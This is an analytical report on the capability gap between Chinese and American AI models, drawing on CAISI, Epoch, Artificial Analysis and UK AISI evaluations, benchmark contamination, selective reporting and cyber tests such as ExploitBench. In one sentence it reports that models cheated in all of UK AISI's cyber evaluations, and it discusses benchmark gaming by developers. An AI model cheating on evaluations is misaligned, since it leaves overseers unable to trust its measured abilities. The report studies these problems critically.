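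Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points and GPT-5.5 60 on the Intelligence Index. That 8-point gap can't be compared directly with the gap between their CAISI scores, 800 and 1260, because the Index averages test results and CAISI's scale measures odds.

| Who counted | Models compared | Period | Counting rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | May 2026 | Nearest equivalent, and distance between trend lines | About 8 months |
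| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | April 2026 | Earliest closed model with the same score | 2.2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to December 2025 | Daily average | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models | January to May 2026 | Daily average, generous matching | 4 months (6 with strict matching) |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | October 2026 | Age of the same level of ability | 6 to 7 months |
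| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | Days since a closed model reached the score | 93 days |

### Is the gap widening?

Some evidence suggests that China has been falling further behind. In Epoch's US-China data, Alibaba's best model of July 2025 and its September flagship both scored 145.3, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November. By December no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis, found a similar lag in an independent test, where open models still hadn't caught up with o1's advance after 11 months.

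Epoch's open-weight figure also rose, from three months to four. The first figure is an average over almost three years, but the second covers only five months, during which the open-weight record rose just a few times. A single late release could account for much of the increase.

Other estimates show the gap narrowing. UK AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Raschka's release-day figures fall from 130 days for R1 to 95 days for K3 and 64 days for K3.1 Pro.

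Moving a chart's starting date by a few weeks can make a narrowing gap look like a widening one. On the Intelligence Index, the widest gap on record is the 9.8 months for DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, so almost any later model looks like progress by comparison. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, about a month after V3.

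CAISI's trend lines partly avoid this problem because they use every frontier model since o1, but few Chinese models qualify. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a personal blog post about a chart whose scores match CAISI's, lists only eight, from R1 at about 150 points to V4 Pro at about 800. That is a gain of about 650 points in 15 months, or 43 a month, while American models seem to have gained about 54 a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If both rates continued, China would fall another month behind every five months.

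Eight models are too few to establish this. If DeepSeek's delayed V4 had come out two months earlier, the Chinese speed would have been 50 points a month and most of the difference would have disappeared. The two speeds also cover different periods. The blog post describes the slopes as similar and puts China six to nine months behind throughout. CAISI's statement that America "tends to lead" by roughly eight months also describes a steady lag.

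CAISI's July chart allows a better check than comparing speeds by eye. The shading around each line shows which straight lines are consistent with the data at the 95% confidence level. If a line as steep as the American one fits inside the Chinese shading, the data are consistent with both countries improving equally fast.

Most of these results fit a roughly steady lag in months, with a growing gap in ability because everyone's models are improving faster. This conclusion is weak for the second half of 2026 because CAISI has published no general score for Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro. Points at the ends of a trend line affect its slope the most, so their scores could change the Chinese trend more than most of the eight already on it.

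## Whether public benchmarks flatter Chinese models

DeepSeek and CAISI disagree about how good V4 Pro is, mainly because they used different tests. On DeepSeek's tests, the model performed as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old when it came out. On CAISI's, it performed as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old by then.

Both sets of scores may be accurate. CAISI repeated DeepSeek's run of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got the same result. It also reproduced Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and a 2026 mathematics competition. Neither company seems to have invented the numbers that CAISI checked.

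### Where the Chinese models keep up

CAISI's scores can be used to compare each Chinese model with an American model that the Chinese developer's results or claims put it close to. The American model is Opus 4.6 for V4 Pro and Opus 4.8 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 is the upper end of the range in which Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability.

| Benchmark (scores in %) | Tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
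|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 74 | 72 | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97 | 92 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 95 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 94 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 75.3 | 87.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32 | 46 | 39.3 | 48.4 |
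| ExploitBench (hacking) | Yes | Not run | Not run | 21.4 | 38.1 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 44 | 60 | 41.7 | 60.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | Not run | Not run |

DeepSeek's claim to match Opus 4.6 holds up in science and mathematics. Even GPT-5.5, the best American model in CAISI's May evaluation, scored only six points higher than V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, though it led by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2.

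The close results in mathematics are weak evidence of parity, because every model in the table scored above 90%. OTIS-AIME has only 30 questions, so V4 Pro's five-point lead over Opus 4.6 comes to about one and a half questions. GPQA-Diamond has a similar problem, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the Intelligence Index in September 2026 because the best models had nearly mastered it.

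Even results on a public benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, give reason to doubt Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.2. The model scored 12 points below Opus 4.8 and about four below Opus 4.6. But Z.ai limited its claim to "similar token consumption", and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with its longest reasoning setting, so the two comparisons aren't quite the same.

V4 Pro was 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is also public, so the wide gaps are not confined to private tests. They appear mostly in abstract reasoning and in tasks that take many steps with software tools. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a similar view from Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, who considers Chinese models broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

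### Did the developers train on the tests?

Ji and Pedone reported in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that when K3 came out in July, some people on social media accused Chinese developers of "benchmaxxing". They meant that the companies train models to do well on standard tests at the expense of general usefulness. Benchmaxxing is broader than contamination, in which a test's questions or answers end up in the training data. A company can avoid contamination and still spend months training its model on very similar questions.

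Researchers have found good evidence that at least one Chinese model was trained on benchmark questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public set of competition problems. The model completed the rest word for word about 55% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the questions in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so about 4% of the time. On problems published after Qwen2.5 came out, the Qwen model completed none.

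Public benchmarks also flatter American models. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave leading models a description of a software fault without the code and asked which file contained it. The best model was right 76% of the time on SWE-Bench Verified, but no model exceeded 53% on software from outside the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-Bench Verified after finding that leading American models, including its own, could reproduce some of the solutions from memory.

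If contamination mainly inflated Chinese scores, Chinese models should lose much more than American ones between SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI has results on both for seven models:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (%) | PortBench (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | 19 |
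| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 33.6 |

The Chinese models scored much lower on the private test than on the public one, but so did GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that scored within three points of V4 Pro on both. Opus 4.8's score fell almost as much as V4 Pro's. Opus 4.8's odds of success were roughly 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on each test, so the gap between them, measured in odds, stayed about the same. GLM-5.2's gap with GPT-5.5 was wider on the private test.

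This is decent evidence that contamination isn't the main reason for V4 Pro's and GLM-5.2's good public scores. It isn't conclusive, because fixing a bug in a program is a different task from rewriting a program in another language, and all seven models may have seen SWE-Bench material in training. A better experiment would give the models new tasks of the same kind as the old ones and measure how much each model's score fell.

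### Choosing which results to publish

DeepSeek could also have made V4 Pro look better without training on any test, by reporting only the tests it did well on. CAISI found that V4 Pro did worse on several tests that DeepSeek's report had left out, including ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. PortBench was missing too, but DeepSeek had no way to run it. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, one of the areas where the model was clearly behind Opus 4.8.

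Selective reporting explains the two-month figure better than contamination does, because it requires no cheating and the omitted tests are known. American companies also choose what to put in their launch tables, so a fair comparison needs someone other than the developers to choose the tests.

Developers sometimes publish their own bad results. In October 2026 Moonshot published a comparison in which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 38.1% on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of research tasks that a model carries out through typed commands. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3% (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). In the same table, K3.1 Pro beat both on long coding jobs, scoring 51.7 to Opus's 46.3 and Astra's 42.5.

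### Tests that nobody outside can check

Keeping PortBench's tasks private makes it harder to train models on them, but also harder for outsiders to criticise the test. CAISI says the test has models rewrite command-line programs and counts how many hidden checks each new version passes. In May it promised a fuller description later. Without the tasks, outsiders can't tell whether some are faulty, whether the choice of programming languages favours certain models, or whether CAISI scored the answers correctly. This lack of outside scrutiny is a greater concern because CAISI's instructions include promoting American AI.

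CAISI says it committed to the overall set of benchmarks in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". This addresses the suspicion that CAISI ran, say, twenty tests and published the nine on which DeepSeek did worst. But it doesn't show that the set was balanced, and readers have to take CAISI's word for when it chose the benchmarks. One chart in the evaluation is also selective. To contrast its findings with DeepSeek's, CAISI plotted only tests on which V4 Pro trailed, though the full table, earlier on the same page, includes the model's good results in mathematics.

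For the July evaluation, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers, so the Chinese companies never received the private tasks. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, which meant the tasks left CAISI's machines. Nothing suggests that either company trained on them, and the hidden checks presumably stayed with CAISI. Still, the American companies are more likely than the Chinese ones to have had a chance to see PortBench's questions.

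The best reason to trust the private results is that they don't all come from CAISI. The ARC Prize Foundation owns ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. V4 Pro was as far behind GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 as on PortBench. The foundation calls this set of tasks "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them.

Private tests don't always favour American models. The software company Zapier keeps private 657 of the office tasks in its AutomationBench, which a model must complete across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Kimi K3 scored 53% on the private tasks in July, the highest of any model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. In October K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by 73% to 70%. Chinese models can evidently do well on tasks they haven't seen, so the results on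 PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 probably reflect the kind of work in those tests as well as their secrecy.

### What Arena's voters can judge

Arena, whose front-end coding ranking made K3 famous, avoids leaked questions by having no fixed list. The developers who vote also set the tasks, such as building a web page or a small app. K3's first score was preliminary, but the model led in six of the seven kinds of front-end work that Arena ranks separately.

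The votes show what people prefer, which matters for websites. A voter comparing two finished pages will easily notice an ugly layout but may miss a security hole or code that another programmer couldn't maintain. Blind voting hides the maker's name, but it doesn't help voters find such flaws. A short task also won't show whether a model can keep a large project working for several days.

Companies can get an advantage on Arena too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers tested many private versions of a model on Arena and then published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Each score is partly luck, so the highest of 27 will usually overstate how good that version is. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, which they could use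 for training. Arena's operators disputed parts of the study. The main beneficiaries it identified were American companies, so it gives no reason to think that Arena's rules flatter Chinese models in particular.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on three versions of one index

The current version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The index is mainly in English, so it won't capture any advantage Chinese models have when working in Chinese.

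AA-Briefcase, one of the most heavily weighted tests, makes up 15% of the index. It has models work on business projects with thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis has other AI models judge the results, converts their verdicts to an Elo score, subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so an Elo score of 1,500 counts as 50%. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to a model's total.

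Artificial Analysis's judge models all come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It uses several companies' models to reduce bias, since a language model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Having no Chinese judges could still lower Chinese models' scores, but a model trained on Claude's answers could get higher scores from a Claude judge.

The index has changed repeatedly, and old and new scores are not comparable. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it scored 55 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Moonshot's older K3 scores 44 on that version, 11 points lower, although it scored 57 on an earlier version in July.

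| Model | Version 4.1 (July) | Version 4.3 (September and October) | Version 5 (27 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | No score given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | No score given |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | No score given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not yet released | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not yet released | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not yet released | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not yet released | 55 | 46 |

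K3.1 Pro was three points behind Opus 5.5 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. Four days after K3.1 Pro's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, and the gap grew to 12 points. The new version raised the share of private tests, or tests with hidden answers, from 45% to 60% of the index. A natural conclusion is that the public tests had overstated K3.1 Pro's ability.

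The earlier revisions suggest that secrecy isn't what hurts Chinese models. Between July and September, Artificial Analysis raised the private share from 20% to 45%, a bigger increase than in October. K3 lost 13 points, but Sol lost 12 and Fable 5 lost 10. If secrecy were the cause, K3 should have fallen much further than Sol.

The October revision also changed the kind of work the index covers. Version 5 gives 15% of its weight to Terminal-Bench Science, a public test on which Moonshot's own table showed K3.1 Pro 25 points behind Opus 5.5. If Artificial Analysis found a similar difference, that test alone accounts for almost four points of the new 12-point gap. The revision also removed GDPval-AA, a public test of professional tasks on which K3.1 Pro (Elo 1,846) had been nearly level with Opus 5.5 (1,866).

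The other big addition, FrontierCode 2.0, is private. It has 132 coding tasks and grades each change by whether the software's maintainers would accept it. A single serious failure reduces a task's score to zero. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new version, lists scores of 25.5% for K3.1 Pro, 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 28% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

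K3.1 Pro's results against Opus 5.5 on four other tests also show no clear pattern between public and private tests. It led on the private AutomationBench and, by 31% to 26%, on GDP.pdf, a public test of reading long documents. It trailed by 52% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, which is public, and by 25% to 32% on CritPt, a physics test whose answers are hidden.

K3.1 Pro's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of jobs done through typed commands, deserves some suspicion. It scored 67%, while K3 had scored 13% three months earlier. Over the same period, Moonshot's score rose by only 15 points on the private AutomationBench tasks and by two on CritPt. Artificial Analysis measured the Terminal-Bench jump, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a slightly lower score of 65.7%. Moonshot attributes the model's gains to a much larger round of reinforcement learning covering hundreds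 of kinds of work. Some of that practice may have closely resembled the test. But the model also did well in UK AISI's new hacking simulations, which suggests that it learned something more general about working with software tools.

### Where the "3 percent" came from

On 9 October 2026 the state-run newspaper China Daily reported that China's best models had narrowed the performance gap with American ones "to around 3 percent, the lowest on record". It attributed the figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, but did not name the test behind it.

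凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from four days earlier, gives the missing details. Bloomberg analyst Robert Lea had used scores from LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions to limit contamination. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point gap is about 2.8% of Anthropic's score, which rounds to 3%.

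The 97% figure compares two models on one benchmark, so it doesn't mean that Chinese models can do 97% of what American ones can. Converting it into a lag in months would require knowing how quickly LiveBench scores rise. Percentages also make a gap look small when both scores are high. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 of the 100 available points and Anthropic's model lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more.

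Bloomberg Intelligence's series does show Chinese models catching up on this measure. The gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that it had fallen to 6% in June. But V4.1 Flash ranked only sixth in September, and three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Lea himself warned that such rankings change.

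The "record" is also a record only within Bloomberg's series. The same China Daily article cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March, two months before Bloomberg's figure of 9%. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, released less than three weeks after the article, an updated V4.1 Flash scored 45% lower than Opus 5.5 (32 against 58).

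## Cyber tests of Kimi K3, and how testing conditions change results

The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking benchmark, in CAISI's report of 8 July 2026, and about 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that UK AISI and CAISI published fifteen days later. That difference is small, but prompts, time limits and other settings can change a score much more. These settings matter for K3 because the joint assessment is the only test of it that the US government has published.

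### What the two governments found

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives a model each browser flaw along with its patch. It divides the work of building an attack into 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice. Software checks each milestone, so the result doesn't depend on a human or AI judge. The score is the share of milestones reached, so K3 could score 32% without completing any of the 41 tasks.

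The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model reached the highest milestone | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
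| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The decimals come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

K3's zero looks less damning because the best public American models had done no better two months earlier. In May, Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and none reached the highest milestone on any task under their standard conditions. Only Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview did, on 18 of the 41 tasks.

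K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step it reached is a better guide to its ability. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. But the simulation has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack route its designers deliberately built in. A well-defended network would be harder for both K3 and the American models.

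### The limits of the assessment

The testers called their results preliminary, and the tests covered only hacking. They ran a "selective set" of tests because of K3's hosting setup, which they didn't describe. Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights, so the testers couldn't download K3 and run it themselves, as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2.

Basing the overall hacking estimate on ExploitBench alone may have lowered K3's result. K3 got 60% as far as the American models in the network simulation but earned 42% of their score on ExploitBench. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a model that is unusually weak at building exploits will look worse overall if the estimate measures only that skill.

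The assessment's text also doesn't name the leading American models. In CAISI's report two weeks earlier, the highest score on ExploitBench was Mythos Preview's 57.2%. The American models averaged 76.2% this time, so the group was stronger, the testers scored more generously, or both.

K3 can still be roughly compared with American models. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% in CAISI's earlier test, both higher than K3's 32.2% in the later one. GLM-5.2 took both tests and scored lower in the earlier one, so K3 probably would have too. K3 was therefore behind Opus 4.8 in hacking, though it had beaten that model in several of July's general rankings.

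NIST updated its page on 12 August without saying what had changed. The main findings seem unchanged, since every figure that appears both there and in The Decoder's account of the assessment matches. The updated page still describes the release of K3's weights as upcoming, although Moonshot had released them more than two weeks earlier, so the update doesn't appear to reflect new tests on the downloaded model.

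UK AISI had planned to test K3 on the same tasks as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro once the weights were released, but its list of posts up to 26 October includes no result. Its next published test of a Moonshot model, in December, was of K3.1 Pro.

### Why GLM-5.2 has two scores

Neither CAISI's report nor the joint assessment explains why GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4%. Chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. CAISI gave the first score a margin of 0.9 points, apparently a standard error. If the second score had the same margin, a difference of three points or more would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

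A change in scoring could easily produce a difference of this size. Lee and Brumley run each model three times on each task and credit it with every milestone it reaches in any run. This gives a higher score than averaging the runs would, because a model that succeeds once and fails twice gets full credit. CAISI's report doesn't mention such a rule.

In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) ran DeepSeek's small V4 Flash model three times on each of 21 ExploitBench tasks. The model reached 3.51 of the 16 milestones in an average run, or 21.9%. Combining the three runs raised its score to 25.3%. This 3.4-point increase is very close to GLM-5.2's three-point increase, but the similarity doesn't prove that the testers changed the rule.

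The number of turns is another possibility. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one action. CAISI allowed 300 turns in the first test, but the joint assessment doesn't give the limit for the second. Until the testers publish both setups in full, it is safer to compare K3 with GLM-5.2 within the joint assessment, where K3 led by about eight points, than to compare scores across the two documents.

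### Prompts, hosting and safeguards

A prompt changed GLM-5.2's scores by more than the unexplained change on ExploitBench. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with instructions from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without them. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one of these tests, two points above Opus 4.8. A tester who didn't know about the instructions could have reported that GLM-5.2 was behind.

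The computers that run a model can also affect its results. Developers often reduce the memory a model needs by quantising it, which means storing each weight less precisely. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about one at 8 bits, but the rounding can make the model slightly worse. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai itself seems to offer that version to customers.

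CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, but both were for tests made up of separate questions, which might not reveal small errors that build up over hundreds of steps. Still, running the downloaded model gave CAISI control over the settings. CAISI warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards.

Even careful testers get different scores on the same test. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, the test of fixing software, tend to be lower than other testers' scores. It thinks the likely reasons are its prompts, its token limits and its scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and keeps it working).

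The American models also ran with their system-level safeguards off. These filters block dangerous requests and are normally on for customers. For its July report, CAISI left every model's own trained tendency to refuse in place. The K3 assessment doesn't cover that point.

Turning off the filters makes sense for comparing how good each country's models are at hacking. With the filters on, the American models might have scored badly because they weren't allowed to try. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the work, so they didn't need to be turned off. But the result doesn't show how much help an ordinary user could get. On that measure, the gap between K3 and the American models would be smaller, and K3 might be ahead.

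Cheating is another source of error. Two days before the K3 assessment came out, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to resist cheating by using secret values that change each time and checking every run afterward. The joint assessment doesn't discuss whether any model cheated in The Last Ones.

### Whether the tests hold Chinese models back

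Some people who use Chinese models for security work think the government tests underestimate those models. They say testers have more practice with American models at elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. They also say the testers' limits suit models that reason briefly.

UK AISI partly agrees. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the setup used to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do at best, because the institute hadn't tried to optimise for them. The same could easily apply to K3, which the institute tested within a week of release.

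The complaint is most specific about token limits. A model that writes more while reasoning reaches the limit sooner, and K3 seems to use about twice as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same is true in hacking, K3 could do only about half as much work as Sol before reaching the 100-million-token limit in The Last Ones. K3 might have got further than step 17 with a higher limit, but UK AISI and CAISI gave no result for one.

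Two of CAISI's other tests, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, penalize models that write a lot even more. They have a limit of one million "weighted" tokens. Each token a model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 0.02. A model that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and reads ten million in all therefore uses 615,000 of its million. If it wrote twice as much to do the same job, it would use 915,000.

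The token argument is much weaker for ExploitBench, where K3 was furthest behind. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of tokens to avoid putting models that reason at length at a disadvantage. CAISI did the same in its GLM-5.2 test. If the joint team kept that rule, K3 could reason at any length in each turn.

The main reply to the complaint is that a bigger token allowance helps American models too. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks were solved only with ten million tokens or more, and that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models gained the most. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could usually complete hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it could complete tasks that take about four hours.

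A higher limit could therefore widen the gap instead of closing it. UK AISI didn't report whether Chinese and American models of the same age gain equally from more tokens, but it did repeat its comparison with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million and with 96 tasks instead of 70. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same American models, so the token limit doesn't explain those two models' lag on short hacking tasks.

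Models can also do badly because they stop too early. Lee and Brumley tried sending reminders during a run, for instance when a model stopped. With reminders, GPT-5.5 reached the middle level of milestones on 22 flaws instead of 13, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached it on three instead of none. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. No single setting was best for every model. CAISI had reminders switched on when it tested GLM-5.2.

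Kang and colleagues found a much larger effect in MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. On 21 ExploitBench tasks, it scored 32.4% when each run ended as soon as the model stopped on its own, and 67.0% when they kept it working for up to 2,000 turns and changed how the surrounding software handled its notes. This is good evidence that a standard test can miss half of what a model can do. The result doesn't show that MiMo is better than GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6% on the same tasks with only 300 turns and wasn't given the longer run.

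For K3, under-elicitation could plausibly explain several steps in The Last Ones and some points on ExploitBench. It is less likely to explain the whole difference between 32% and 76%, because the American models also worked under limits.

### A short lag and a wide gap

The K3 result came out in the same month as UK AISI's finding that open-weight models' lag in hacking had narrowed to four to seven months. Both can be right, because each compares Chinese models with different American ones.

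UK AISI looked for the closed model that GLM-5.2 most resembled. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched both GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, from novice to expert. The K3 assessment instead compared K3 with the best American models available in July. A Chinese model could be only a few months behind those models and still score less than half as much as they did, if those months included the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

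UK AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its result on short tasks whether open-weight models would make the same jump. K3 had not made that jump by July, at least on ExploitBench. Since then, UK AISI has estimated a lag of about four months for K3.1 Pro, and Epoch AI has estimated six to seven months for the best open-weight model in October.

The narrower lag matters more because the Chinese models cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. About 70 attempts with V4 Pro would therefore cost as much as one with Opus. A test that gives every model ten attempts doesn't account for this price difference, though the lower price doesn't make V4 Pro as capable as Opus.

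### What a hacking score says about general ability

UK AISI wrote that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities. Results can differ even between kinds of security work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep put GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. But GLM-5.2 was far behind on ExploitBench, which starts after someone has found the flaw.

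The long network simulation is a better test of general ability than ExploitBench, because a model has to plan and keep track of its work over many steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or the ability to keep a long job going. Clark favours the more general explanation. He thinks open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones, and he saw signs that Moonshot had tuned K3 for benchmarks. He works for one of Moonshot's competitors, but his view fits CAISI's finding that Chinese models do worst on long practical tasks.

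The Decoder suggested another explanation, which isn't in the official assessment. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained its model on Claude's answers would collect plenty of programming and general knowledge but few examples of serious hacking. If K3 was trained this way, it could be close to Claude on ordinary benchmarks but weak on ExploitBench.

This explanation could account for K3's results, but it doesn't fit GLM-5.2. Three American agencies have accused its maker, Z.ai, of distillation too, so if the explanation were right, GLM-5.2 should also be weaker in hacking than in general. But CAISI found it about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

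Before K3 appeared, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputed the White House's claim that distilled models never match the full performance of the original. Its example was the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. ExploitBench doesn't support that example. In Lee and Brumley's standard test, GLM-5.1 triggered 13 of the 41 flaws, while Opus 4.7 triggered 24.

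Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.3, is a better example of what a Chinese company can do without Claude's blocked answers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests in August, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the hacking ability as a by-product of trying to build a better coding model, although Z.ai had deliberately added training material for it. If K3 was weak because it had practised too little, its low score in July is weak evidence of how capable Moonshot's models are in other areas.

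Moonshot has since shown that a developer can also lower a model's cyber score on purpose. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from parts of K3.1 Pro's training but kept general programming tasks, because it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a comparable version without these limits scored 90.5%. The limits therefore doubled the failure rate. K3.1 Pro still beat GPT-6 Astra at practical computing tasks in Moonshot's tests.

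These are the company's own figures, and it has good reason to look responsible before selling shares to the public. But if the figures are right, the British result from December understates how good a hacking model Moonshot could have released.

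## What tests of released models leave out: unreleased systems, chips and military use

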